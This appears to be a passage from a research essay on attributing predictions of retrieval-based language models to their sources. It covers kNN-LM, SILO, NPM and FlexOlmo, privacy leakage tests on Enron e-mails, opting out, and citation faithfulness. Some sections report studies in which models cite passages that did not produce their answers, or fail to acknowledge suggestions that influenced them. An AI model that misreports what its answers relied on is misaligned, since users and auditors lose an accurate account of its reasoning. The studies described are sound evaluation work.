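One reply is that the encoder only selects passages, and all the probability in p_kNN comes from words that somebody wrote. That may be enough for deciding whom to credit or pay. But someone who asks why the model made a prediction usually also wants to know why these passages counted and thousands of others on the same subject did not.

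Min and colleagues also tested how much the encoder matters to SILO's accuracy. They replaced parts of the system with Pythia, a model of similar size trained on the Pile, a large corpus that includes many copyrighted books. Perplexity improved considerably when Pythia was the base model, but much less when it was only the encoder. They conclude that SILO's encoder works well on kinds of text it was not trained on. However, two encoders can retrieve different passages and still predict equally well, in which case a publisher's credit depends on which encoder the developer chose.

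### Two routes from a text to a prediction

When the datastore holds the base model's own training text, as in the main experiment of Khandelwal and colleagues, a sentence can affect a prediction through both retrieval and training. Contribution shares measure only the effect of retrieval, so a sentence with a share of zero may still have affected the prediction through the model's parameters.

SILO addresses this by training on one corpus and storing another, so stored text can't influence predictions through training unless it also appears in the training corpus. Min and colleagues removed overlaps between their training corpus and the Pile's validation and test text, but five of their eight datastores come from the Pile's training text. Overlap is most likely in computer code. The base model trained on 59 billion tokens of permissively licensed code from GitHub, and the code datastore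 is a sample of GitHub files under all kinds of license. Min and colleagues cite an estimate that about 13 percent of GitHub code has a permissive license, so some files are probably in both places. They also did not filter personal information out of the training corpus, so someone who has an e-mail deleted from the datastore may still be named in a chat log that the base model trained on.

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) directly tested the two routes in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*. They imagined a company that offers a kNN-LM to the public and measured how much private text an outsider could recover from it. The private text was about 500,000 e-mails from the energy company Enron, and the public text was WikiText-103. They used GPT-2 either as released or after further training on the e-mails. They counted phone numbers, e-mail addresses and web links as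 personal identifiers.

| Base model trained on the e-mails | Datastore | Perplexity | Identifiers recovered | Passages largely reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | none | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | none | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| no | e-mails | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| yes | e-mails | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |
| yes | Wikipedia | 21.46 | not given | 561 |

The last two rows show the effect of replacing every e-mail in the datastore while keeping a model trained on those e-mails. The number of reconstructed passages fell by only 14.5 percent, from 656 to 561. The neighbors listed beside those 561 passages would all have been Wikipedia text.

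Huang and colleagues conclude that a private datastore leaks more than a model trained on the same private text. Their figures support this for identifiers (35 against 28), but the system with the datastore leaked slightly fewer whole passages (591 against 620). Both methods can evidently leak a lot of private text, and the system that used both leaked the most.

They also replaced only the identifiers in the datastore with a marker, a dummy phrase or a public identifier of the same kind. If the model that computed the query and p_LM had trained on the original e-mails, an outsider could still recover between 16 and 23 identifiers. If it had trained on cleaned e-mails, the outsider could recover none in nearly every setting and never more than one.

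Another experiment by Huang and colleagues nearly isolates the effect of the encoder. The datastore held only Wikipedia text, and an unmodified GPT-2 computed both the query and p_LM. Only a separate copy of the model, used to compute the keys, had trained on the e-mails. They still counted 54 reconstructed passages, compared with none when no part of the system had trained on the e-mails. The private e-mails could have affected the output only through the vectors assigned to Wikipedia passages. The number is small, and the measure accepts partial matches, but the result suggests that an encoder can bring in information from text absent from the datastore.

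### A model with no base share

One answer to the objection about the base model is to build a language model without one. *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a model, NPM. It fills a blank in a sentence with a phrase copied from a reference corpus, which serves as the datastore. NPM has no output layer that scores a fixed vocabulary, so it has no p_LM and no retrieval weight.

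NPM uses an encoder to compute a vector for every token in the reference corpus. It then reads the sentence with the blank and computes two query vectors, one for the first token of the missing phrase and one for the last. For each place where a candidate phrase occurs in the corpus, it compares the start query with the phrase's first token and the end query with its last token. The phrase's score is the sum over all its occurrences:

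score(phrase) = Σ [ exp(sim(q_start, c_first)) + exp(sim(q_end, c_last)) ]

Here c_first and c_last are the vectors of the first and last tokens of one occurrence. The similarity sim is the inner product of two vectors divided by the square root of their dimension. The phrase with the highest score fills the blank.

In one of the paper's examples, the sentence is "Hagios Demetrios is located in" followed by a blank, and the corpus contains a passage that calls Saint Demetrius the patron saint of Thessaloniki. Suppose the search finds that passage and two others, with these invented similarities:

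| Occurrence | Start similarity | End similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki, passage about the saint | 2.0 | 1.5 | 11.9 |
| Thessaloniki, second passage | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Athens | 2.2 | 2.0 | 16.4 |

*Thessaloniki* scores higher than *Athens*, 17.3 to 16.4, although the closest single match is the passage about Athens. The passage about the saint supplies 69 percent of the winning score, and the other passage about Thessaloniki supplies the rest. Unlike the weights in a kNN-LM, these scores don't have to add up to one, so deleting a passage lowers its phrase's score by exactly the amount it contributed. Deleting either passage about Thessaloniki would make *Athens* the answer.

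The list of occurrences therefore accounts for the whole score, but it doesn't account for the similarities, which come from an encoder with 354 million parameters. Min and colleagues started from RoBERTa, an existing language model, and trained it further on 13 billion tokens of news and Wikipedia. They hid phrases that also occurred elsewhere in the same batch of text, such as "the Seattle Seahawks", and adjusted the encoder so that the vectors for the blank moved toward those for the phrase's other occurrences and away from the rest. The training text included Wikipedia as of August 2019, which was also the main reference corpus, so the same article could affect an answer both as a retrieved passage and through the encoder.

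A test with changing facts indicates that the stored text still matters a great deal. Min and colleagues replaced the 2019 Wikipedia with the 2022 version without changing the encoder. Accuracy rose from 2.9 to 17.5 percent on questions whose answers had changed, and barely moved on questions whose answers had stayed the same (18.9 and 19.5 percent). The answers therefore seem to follow the corpus. But T5, an ordinary language model that received retrieved passages in its input, improved at least as much on the changed facts, from 3.0 to 20.1 percent, and those passages were clearly not the only cause of its answers. Changing the corpus can therefore show that stored text affects an answer, but not that it is the only cause.

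For questions of fact, NPM also depends on BM25, a word-matching filter that narrows the corpus to three passages before any vectors are compared. Without this filter, accuracy on one test fell from 34.5 to 16.1 percent. The filter is at least easy to inspect, since anyone can see which words a passage shares with the question. A greater limitation is that NPM fills in blanks and is hard to use for writing continuous text, so it can't replace a kNN-LM in most applications.

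### Removing the Harry Potter books

To show what opting out does in SILO, Min and colleagues used the seven Harry Potter novels. For each novel, they compared predictions of its text using two datastores of about one billion tokens of books. The first included the other six novels, and the second included none of the series.

| System | Average perplexity on the seven novels |
|---|---|
| SILO, base model alone | 17.4 |
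| SILO, datastore without the series | 16.5 |
| SILO, datastore with the other six novels | 12.9 |
| Pythia, no datastore | 10.1 |

Removing the six novels eliminated four fifths of the improvement from retrieval, lowering the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 7.8 to 6.1 percent. The effect held for every novel in the series, so the model's better predictions depended on the stored novels. The other books in the datastore provided the remaining fifth of the improvement.

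The experiment measures how much six novels help with a seventh. This is similar to the case of an author who withdraws earlier books and wants to know whether the model can still imitate them. The experiment does not measure how well SILO would reproduce a novel in the datastore, which is the greater worry in most copyright disputes. Min and colleagues acknowledge that SILO does not by itself prevent copying from the datastore.

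Pythia's result shows why the choice of training text matters. Without any datastore, it predicted the Harry Potter novels better than SILO did with six of them in its datastore. Pythia's training corpus contains the whole series. That explains only part of its lead, because its perplexity was also 35 percent lower than that of SILO's base model on a general collection of copyrighted books, compared with 42 percent lower on Harry Potter. If a developer attached a datastore to Pythia and deleted the series from it, Pythia's own contribution to each prediction would stay the same.

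### What deletion guarantees

After someone deletes an entry from the datastore and its search index, no later prediction contains a term for that entry, whatever the input. This guarantee is exact, and it requires no retraining and no test of whether the removal worked. Min and colleagues are right to contrast it with attempts to remove the effect of training examples from a model's parameters, which have no such guarantee.

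The guarantee covers individual entries, but an owner who asks for deletion usually cares about the text. A book of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 entries, and the developer must find them all. If the developer computed the keys by running the encoder over documents joined end to end, the first keys of the next document also depend on the deleted one. Deleted entries may also have slightly affected the index, because SILO groups its vectors into 4,096 clusters learned from a sample of one million vectors. A developer can remove both effects by recomputing the affected keys and rebuilding the index.

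Copies and quotations are a larger problem. One of Min and colleagues' examples comes from a news article that quotes a wrestler's complaint about how late a television show runs. The top neighbor is another article that quotes the same words from the same podcast. If the publisher of the retrieved article opted out, any third article with the quotation could supply the next word, and the prediction might hardly change.

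Facts are even harder to remove than wording. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) uses MUSE-BOOKS, a benchmark in which a model must forget the text of the Harry Potter novels but keep what it learned from a fan encyclopedia about them. The benchmark treats only the novels' wording as protected and leaves the story's facts available. A kNN-LM with the encyclopedia in its datastore could likewise keep predicting the names of characters and places after every novel was removed.

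Deletion also leaves the parameters unchanged. Anything the base model or the encoder learned from the text remains, as does anything learned by a second network trained earlier to imitate the retrieval distribution. The Enron experiment gives an idea of how much can remain. Deletion guarantees only that the system will behave as if the entry had never been stored. The system behaves as if the text had never existed only when the text was also absent from training and from every other stored document.

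### Whether a person can use the list

SILO's intended uses may not require anyone to read the list of neighbors. A program could add up each publisher's contribution shares over a year and divide a payment in proportion. It would need a rule for redundant passages, but it could handle any number of neighbors.

SILO retrieves 4,096 neighbors for each token of a copyrighted book and 32,768 for each token of a product review. The full list for a 500-token passage from a book would have about 2 million items, many of them repeated, so a person could read only a selection from it.

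Min and colleagues' attribution examples show only the nearest neighbor for each prediction. In one, a passage from the sixth Harry Potter novel describes "a mass breakout from" the prison *Azkaban*. The neighbor is a passage from the fourth novel in which a character recalls who ordered him "to be sent to" *Azkaban*. In another, the words *green light* follow both "a jet of" and the neighbor, which describes the casting of the curse that produces the light. Both neighbors are relevant, and a fan of the books would find them convincing.

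The examples don't show how much the passages contributed. Min and colleagues write that the model assigns a high probability to the correct token "by retrieving highly relevant context", but they report no retrieval weights and no probabilities from the base model. If all 4,096 neighbors had equal weight, the nearest would supply about 0.02 percent of the retrieval distribution. Real weights are uneven, and the top neighbor may well have supplied much more in these two cases.

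An example from computer code is less convincing. A comment in a camera program begins with "Kernel", and the next word is *module*. The nearest neighbor comes from an unrelated networking program, where the same two words follow a copyright notice. Min and colleagues suggest that a system could display such a notice whenever copyrighted text contributes to a prediction. But "kernel module" is a standard phrase in programming, and the base model had trained on 59 billion tokens of code, so it may have predicted *module* confidently without retrieval. If so, with a retrieval weight of 0.2, as in SILO's settings for code, the notice would appear beside a word whose prediction depended little on the networking program.

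### Opting out after SILO

Retrieval made SILO slow. On Wikipedia text, the base model processed about 1,830 tokens per second, compared with 32 for the kNN-LM with a datastore of 410 million tokens. The test machine had an unusually slow disk, so the gap would be smaller on better hardware. Several SILO researchers have since worked on a different way to support opting out that needs no search.

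*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) stores each owner's data in a removable part of the network. FlexOlmo is a mixture-of-experts model, whose layers contain several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Each owner freezes a copy of the same public model and trains one additional expert on private data, along with a vector that the router uses to select tokens for that expert. The developer then combines the experts without seeing the data. The full model has 37 billion parameters, with a public expert and seven others for news, computer code and similar collections. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model.

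Shi and colleagues state that removing an expert "guarantees complete removal of its associated data". The design supports this, because an owner's data affects only that owner's expert and routing vector, and both are removed together. The guarantee assumes that the collections don't overlap. An optional last step also weakens it slightly. Owners may choose public documents that resemble their private ones, and the developer uses these to adjust all the routing vectors, including those that remain after an owner leaves.

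Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of Ai2, the research institute that developed FlexOlmo, said that an owner could leave "without any major damage" (Ai2, 2025). But an owner can withdraw only a whole collection. To remove a single article, a newspaper would have to retrain its expert, whereas in SILO it could delete the article's entries.

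FlexOlmo also has no list of passages. The router's weights show how much each expert contributed to a layer's output, but later layers process that output, so the weights don't divide the final probability among the experts. Even if they did, they would only identify a collection of billions of tokens. FlexOlmo shows that a system can have SILO's guarantee of removal without attribution to individual texts.

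Shi and colleagues tested whether an outsider could recover training documents from FlexOlmo. With the mathematics expert included, they recovered 0.7 percent of 10,000 sampled mathematics documents nearly word for word. A separate model trained on the same data reproduced 1.6 percent. The public model, which had never trained on this collection, still reproduced 0.1 percent, apparently because some documents are so predictable that a model can complete them without having seen them. The reappearance of a text in a model's output therefore does not prove that an attempt to remove it failed.

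Later systems have made different compromises. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces most of the full-size experts with small additions to the public one. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) reports that FlexMoRE's best version outperforms a comparable model with full-size experts, with less than a third of the parameters. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that FlexOlmo's routing vectors are initially the average of vectors computed from the private documents, so an owner who contributes an expert also reveals that average. Anyone who already has the average keeps it even if the owner later removes the expert.

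Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extend the approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. They found that keeping the shared parts of the network frozen, as FlexOlmo does, made the experts significantly worse at these stages. Their system, BAR, therefore lets some experts change the shared layers and then averages the changed versions. BAR makes it easy to replace an expert with a better one, but if someone removed the mathematics expert without redoing the merge, the averaged layers would still carry some effect of the mathematics data. FlexOlmo avoids this problem because its experts never change the shared layers.

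Other researchers use removable experts to control dangerous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves this knowledge into certain experts, so that a developer can keep the full model for authorized users and release a version without those experts. The method then applies a light round of unlearning, which adjusts the remaining parameters to suppress any dangerous knowledge that is left, apparently because removing the experts was not enough.

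*GRIP* (2026) found that existing unlearning methods for these models often train the router to avoid the experts that hold the knowledge, without removing the knowledge itself. Someone with full access to the model can recover it by forcing text through those experts. A deleted datastore entry can't be recovered this way, because its vector and token are both gone.

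## Neighbors that contribute without supporting the answer

A neighbor in a kNN-LM adds probability only to the token stored with it, and the calculation does not check whether the passage makes the resulting statement true. A passage contributes to a prediction if some of the predicted token's probability comes from it, and it supports a statement if a reader could rightly infer the statement from it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call these two kinds of source contributive and corroborative, and point out that researchers use "attribution" for both. A corroborative source lets a reader check an answer, but it does little to explain why the model gave a wrong one.

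### Four combinations

Geng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about which two rivers meet in the town where Copsi, an eleventh-century earl of Northumbria, went to live. The model has to continue "The two rivers are". The correct answer is the Ouse and the Foss, which meet in York. Three of the passages below came from their search, and the one about Lewes is invented.

| Passage | Next word | Contributes to *Ouse* | Supports the answer |
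|---|---|---|---|
| "York is a historic walled city at the confluence of the rivers" | Ouse | yes | yes |
| "The Sussex town of Lewes stands on the River" | Ouse | yes | no |
| "William made Copsi earl of Northumbria and sent him back to York" | no river | no | yes |
| "Two Rivers Press was" | founded | no | no |

The river at Lewes is a different Ouse, so that passage would raise the probability of the right word without supporting the answer. The answer does depend on the Copsi passage, because the York passage alone doesn't show that York is the right town. But the Copsi passage contains no river's name, so its contribution share is zero. A kNN-LM adds up tokens from separate passages, so the shares can't reflect a passage that supplies only one step of an inference.

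Word order also affects which passages the search finds. "The Ouse and the Foss meet in York" would support the answer as well as the York passage does. But a key depends only on the text before its token, and the only word before "Ouse" is "The". The words that make the sentence good evidence come after "Ouse", so they can't help the search find it.

In the illustration, the base model gives *Ouse* a probability of 0.02 and *founded* 0.01. Retrieval gives them 0.04 and 0.15, and the mixture gives them 0.03 and 0.08. The retrieval weight λ is therefore 0.5, which is higher than any in Geng and colleagues' experiments. But *founded* would still be more likely than *Ouse* at a λ of 0.1, with a probability of 0.024 compared to 0.022.

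### Lower perplexity, lower scores

Geng and colleagues tested whether a datastore that lowers perplexity also makes a model better at answering questions. They used three base models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) and two datastores, Wiki and Math. Wiki has 610 million tokens, nearly three quarters of them from news and the rest from Wikipedia articles and reviews. Math has 200 million tokens from about 3,900 mathematics textbooks. For each model and datastore, they chose the settings that gave the lowest perplexity on similar text, then used those settings for 20 tasks (their 2024 preprint gives 22 but lists the same 20).

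These are some of the results for Llama 2. For the task scores, higher is better.

| Test | Llama 2 alone | With Wiki | With Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on WikiText-103 | 10.63 | 9.74 | 11.33 |
| Perplexity on mathematics textbooks | 7.90 | 8.75 | 7.23 |
| Sentiment of customer reviews | 74.55 | 76.95 | 73.70 |
| Natural Questions (questions typed into a search engine) | 23.18 | 22.53 | 21.14 |
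| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.81 | 38.31 | 41.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.83 | 12.05 | 13.48 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 69.37 | 70.32 | 68.98 |

Each datastore lowered perplexity on text of its own kind and raised it on the other kind. Llama 3 and Mistral showed the same pattern, with smaller improvements. The mathematics textbooks made Llama 2 better at predicting textbooks but worse at solving school mathematics problems.

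Nine of the tasks involve classifying a text, for example by topic or sentiment, and Geng and colleagues expected pattern matching to be enough for these. The Wiki datastore raised the score in 18 of the 27 combinations of model and task and lowered it in five, while the Math datastore raised it in ten and lowered it in twelve. On the other eleven tasks, which require knowledge or reasoning, retrieval lowered the score in 56 of 66 comparisons across the three models and two datastores and raised it in nine. Most of these changes were under one point, but the overall decline was statistically significant.

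Part of the perplexity gain also came from repeated text. When Geng and colleagues left out evaluation documents that shared eight-word sequences with the datastore, Llama 2's improvement on WikiText-103 shrank from 8 percent to about 1 percent. Mistral became slightly worse with retrieval than without it on both kinds of text.

The lower scores might have come from a badly chosen λ, so they also searched for the value that gave correct answers the most probability. For three sets of questions that require knowledge, the best λ was about zero, which means not using the Wiki datastore. For three sentiment tasks, it was between 0.09 and 0.22.

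Perplexity can improve while question-answering scores fall, because perplexity averages over every word of a text, while the answer to a question may depend on a single name or number. Neighbors that suggest the right kind of word help with much of the text but do harm when several words of that kind would fit and only one is correct.

### Right kind of word, wrong word

Geng and colleagues print neighbors retrieved for a question about the largest supermarket chain in the United Kingdom. The base model correctly answered Tesco, but the kNN-LM answered Asda. One neighbor came from a news article about shop opening times, where *Asda* follows the words "Supermarket giant". This implies that Asda is a large supermarket, but not that it is the largest. Another neighbor ended in *Tesco*, the first name in a list of the "Big Four" supermarkets. It contributed to the correct answer but didn't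 support it either, because the passage doesn't rank the four.

Another question asks about a four-engine heavy bomber that the United States Army introduced in 1938. The base model correctly answered the B-17, but the kNN-LM answered "The B-25 Mitchell", which has two engines. Of the three neighbors shown in the paper, one ended in *17* and two in *25*. The latter two came from passages about an air show and a trip for lunch in an old warplane. Geng and colleagues attribute mistakes like this one to names that are frequent in the datastore. Similarly, when asked whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson is older, the kNN-LM answered "Terry Gilliam", because *Gilliam* followed *Terry* in the retrieved news stories.

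The third example is a counting problem. Someone has three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, eleven instruments in all. The base model answered correctly, but the kNN-LM answered 10 after retrieving a passage about "a total completion time of" *10* and another about strings of length *10*. Both passages correctly indicate that a number comes next, but they are unrelated to the number of instruments. A datastore would supply the right number only by luck or if it contained the same problem.

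In all of these cases, retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one, so they don't show how often this happens. Geng and colleagues also don't report the neighbors' weights or the base model's probabilities. But λ was only 0.1 or 0.2, which is too small for retrieval to overturn a large lead, so the base model must have been fairly undecided in each case, and its own probabilities contributed to the mistake.

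### A right answer from a mathematics textbook

Irrelevant neighbors can also correct a mistake. In one test, the prompt described a film as "humorous, artsy, and even cute" in a dark and disturbing way, then ended with "The sentence has a tone that is". The correct label was *positive*, but Llama 2 chose *negative*, both on its own and with the Wiki datastore. With the Math datastore, it chose *positive*.

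The three textbook passages in the paper are unrelated to the film. One explains how researchers coded some data, so that "higher scores indicate a more" *positive* response. Another, on the failure of the Intermediate Value Theorem in calculus, reads "This is not a bad nor a" *good* thing. In these tests, a program added up the probabilities of several words for each label, so *good* could count toward *positive*. The passage denies that something is good, but its datastore entry contains only the word *good* and a vector for the text before it, so a neighbor can contribute to a word even when its sentence negates that word.

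Geng and colleagues call this success coincidental. In the 2024 preprint, they went further and concluded that correct answers from kNN-LMs often result from spurious correlations. They left that conclusion out of the published version, which seems right, because one example cannot show how often correct answers arise this way.

### When the correct answer is among the neighbors

To test whether poor retrieval caused the low scores, Geng and colleagues built datastores from the training and test examples of three question sets, so the correct answer was always among the neighbors.

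| Question set | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with datastore | Score alone | Score with datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science, multiple choice) | 255.76 | 9.41 | 55.80 | 95.60 |
| Natural Questions | 112.56 | 8.91 | 23.64 | 46.40 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine two sources) | 158.26 | 8.15 | 25.14 | 49.85 |

The scores rose greatly, but two stayed below 50. Geng and colleagues conclude that kNN-LMs fail to find the correct answer even with perfect retrieval, and that this limits how well they can reason.

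The perplexities suggest a simpler cause, that retrieval had too little weight to override the base model's top choice. The scores without a datastore are those of Llama 3, for which the paper gives a retrieval weight (λ) of 0.1. If this test used the same value, retrieval could add at most 0.1 to the probability of the correct token. If retrieval also put all its probability on the correct token every time, perplexity would be at most 10, and close to 10 where the base model gave that token little probability. All three perplexities are between 8 and 10, so the neighbors probably pointed to the correct token nearly every time. The base model's top choice would still have been predicted wherever its probability exceeded the correct token's by more than about 11 percentage points.

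This would also explain why scores were so much higher on OpenBookQA. There the model only has to compare the listed options, and a probability of 0.1 for each token is far more than a wrong option usually gets. In the other two sets the model has to write the answer, so the correct word must beat every other word in the vocabulary. If so, the test mainly measures the limit that λ places on retrieval, a higher λ would have raised the scores, and the model can write a wrong answer even when the top-ranked passage contains the right one.

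### A faithful record of a bad reason

An honest explanation of an answer should include any irrelevant neighbors that contributed to it. If the article about opening times raised the probability of *Asda*, listing it is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, even though it is a poor reason for the answer. An auditor can calculate how much the article contributed, remove it and see whether the answer changes. A program that searched for supporting passages afterwards would presumably find none showing that Asda is the largest chain, so the auditor would learn that the answer was doubtful but not where it came from.

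Such a record is even more useful when the answer is right. An accuracy test would count the film example as a success. A reader has to look at the neighbors to see that the model got the answer from remarks about coded data and calculus, and that it might well fail on the next film. Hiding irrelevant passages to make the display look better would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful.

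The same list can mislead a reader who instead wants to know whether the answer is true, because people are used to treating a passage beside a statement as a citation. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is* describes a 2025 experiment in which participants trusted a language model's answers more when citations were present, even if the citations had been chosen at random. Participants who opened and examined the citations trusted the answers less. Few readers would accept the calculus passage as evidence about a film, but the Asda passage is about British supermarkets, and a hurried reader could easily take it as confirmation.

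The list of passages is therefore more useful to an auditor than to a reader. A program could serve both by marking which passages contributed and, separately, which support the statement. Identifying the supporting passages would need its own test, because neither the distances nor the weights measure support.

### Citations that are correct but unfaithful

Systems that put retrieved passages into the model's input often have the converse problem. The model generates citations as it does the rest of its text, so it can cite a passage that supports a sentence but had no part in producing it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call such a citation correct but unfaithful. They count a citation as faithful only if the passage was retrieved, supports the claim, and causally affected it.

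Their example is the question of Germany's capital. If a retrieved document contains "The capital of Germany is Berlin", a model may cite it because the answer came from there. But the model may also have produced the answer from its parameters and added the citation because the document matched, which they call post-rationalization. The reader sees the same sentence and citation in both cases.

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters trained to answer from documents with citations. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, added it to a document that did not support the claim, and asked the question again. In one case, they added the name "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage from Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model cited this passage along with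 two of the original ones. It cited such altered documents in 12 percent of cases when they came from unrelated searches, and in 57 percent when the model had marked them as relevant but had not cited them.

Wallat and colleagues summarize this as up to 57 percent of citations lacking faithfulness, which overstates the result. The 57 percent is the proportion of altered documents that the model cited, not the proportion of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The original citations may have been faithful even when the model added a false one. The test is also indirect evidence about correct citations, because the altered documents did not support the claims. It shows that matching words can be enough for the model to cite a document, so some correct citations probably arise in the same way.

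Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared each result with a run without the added words. The added words moved the citation in 14 percent of cases on Natural Questions and in 3 to 15 percent on three other question sets. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

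In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still available. They acknowledge that this citation might count as following instructions, because the model was told to answer only from the passages and the cartoon summary now contained the words of the answer.

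By contrast, if someone added those words followed by *Ledger* to a passage in a kNN-LM's datastore, the passage would have an entry for *Ledger*. If the search returned that entry, it would contribute to the prediction, so listing it would be faithful. But the passage would still be a cartoon summary that doesn't support the answer.

### Where citations and source reports come from

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined what happens inside a model, Llama 3.1 8B, when it decides whether to cite. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal states from one run to the other. In one example, the document gives Kampala as the capital of Uganda and the question asks for that capital. Copying the state at the word *Uganda* in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, although the question was identical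 in both runs. The state at the answer word was not among the most decisive. They conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names between document and question, and can run in parallel with producing the answer. They mapped this process for a single model and very short documents.

Removing a document and running the model again tests the document's influence more directly. *ProvenAI* (2026) applies this test to the question of whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited only the two documents that contain the evidence. Removing one of those two had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed either the answer or the set of citations. Some of the seven may have affected only the citations.

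A system could also ask the model what it relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested this with user-suggested answers. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was present, but at most once in four attempts without it. Nine of eleven leading models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. The other two acknowledged them more often, but also credited many suggestions that had made no difference. Four smaller models reported influence much more accurately after training on examples labeled by this test.

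This test measures whether information changed the model's answer, so a suggestion that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence.

A model's report about the source of its answer depends on some trace of the computation that produced the answer, and is not simply a guess about which document fits. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document after the answer never changed the report. When they instead replaced the internal state left over from answering with the state from a run with a different kind of document, the report changed every time, even though the words of the question and answer were the same. They leave open whether the trace records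 that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model should name "model memory" as the source when an answer comes from its parameters. In a kNN-LM, the base model's share of each word's probability could be used for this.

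## Attributing whole generated passages

A kNN-LM can divide the probability of each word among its sources, but people usually want a source for a whole sentence. The lists for the separate words don't add up to one, because the model searches again for every word, and each search can return different documents. Suppose a kNN-LM is writing about a pianist named Dahl and produces "Dahl was born in Bergen in 1921". The nearest neighbors might be these invented passages:

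| Word | Nearest neighbor | Subject of the article |
|---|---|---|
| born | "Holm was" | a Danish painter |
| Bergen | "The goalkeeper was born in" | a Norwegian footballer |
| 1921 | "He was born in Leeds in" | a British politician |

Each passage contributed to the word it was retrieved for, and each is about somebody's birth, but none mentions Dahl or places a birth in Bergen in 1921. The SILO paper describes SILO's attribution as sentence-level, but the formula assigns sources only to single tokens.

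A document can also contribute heavily to every word of a sentence and still account for little of the sentence's probability as a whole. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, and each word's probability is a sum of contributions from different sources. Multiplying out these sums gives one term for each way of assigning a source to every word. Suppose one document supplied half of the probability of every word in a ten-word sentence. The term in which it supplies all ten words would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent, of the sentence's probability, and terms involving other sources would make up the rest. Averaging the document's shares would give 50 percent, but the average would be the same if the document had supplied all of the probability of five words and none of the probability of the other five.

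Each word the model writes also becomes part of the context and changes the next query, so a passage can influence a word without appearing in that word's list. In one of Geng and colleagues' examples, a kNN-LM answering a question about Terry Richardson wrote "Terry Gilliam". If it had continued, later searches would probably have found passages about Gilliam that fitted the text well, and the passages that led to the wrong name would have appeared in only one word's list.

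### Lower perplexity without better text

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. When a model continues its own text, there is no correct next word, and its mistakes become part of the next query. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, tested whether a datastore helps a model generate text this way. They took 5,000 excerpts from WikiText-103, gave each model the first 100 tokens of each, and had it write the next 150.

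They used two systems, each with and without its datastore of WikiText-103 training text. One was a kNN-LM built on GPT-2 small, with a retrieval weight λ of 0.25. The other was TRIME, with a λ of 0.3, whose developers trained the network with retrieval in place so that it could learn to use retrieved text. Without the datastore, TRIME could still retrieve from text it had recently processed.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | With datastore | TRIME | With datastore |
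|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human-written text (lower is better) | 14.8 | 12.6 | 17.0 | 15.5 |
| MAUVE (higher is better) | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Perplexity of the generated text under GPT-3 (lower is better) | 13.1 | 14.8 | 23.1 | 24.7 |
| RankGen (higher is better) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| Overlap in names with the real continuation (higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

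MAUVE measures how closely a large sample of generated text resembles human writing, and RankGen measures how well a continuation fits its beginning. Neither language model scored clearly better on these measures with its datastore. Other ways of choosing words from the distribution did not change this result for the kNN-LM.

The overlap in names between a continuation and the original text matters most for attribution, because people might expect a model that looks things up to get more names right. This overlap did not rise in either system. The measure is crude, since a continuation can mention different people from the original and still be accurate, but the result gives no reason to trust a name more because retrieved passages appear beside it.

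Wang and colleagues also hired three English teachers and editors to compare 45 pairs of continuations. The raters chose plain GPT-2 51 percent of the time and the kNN-LM 49 percent, and found 37 percent of the choices difficult. All three agreed on only 17 pairs, compared with about 11 expected by chance. 45 pairs are too few to rule out a modest preference for either model, but the results show no sign of a large improvement from the kNN-LM.

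Both GPT-2 and the kNN-LM made serious mistakes. One GPT-2 continuation had a person born in 1584 still alive in 1742, and one kNN-LM continuation had northbound U.S. Route 75 curving both northeast and northwest. Genuine passages about roads could have contributed to both *northeast* and *northwest*. Someone checking each word's neighbors separately might find nothing wrong, because the contradiction appears only when the two words are read together.

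### Reading neighbors beside generated text

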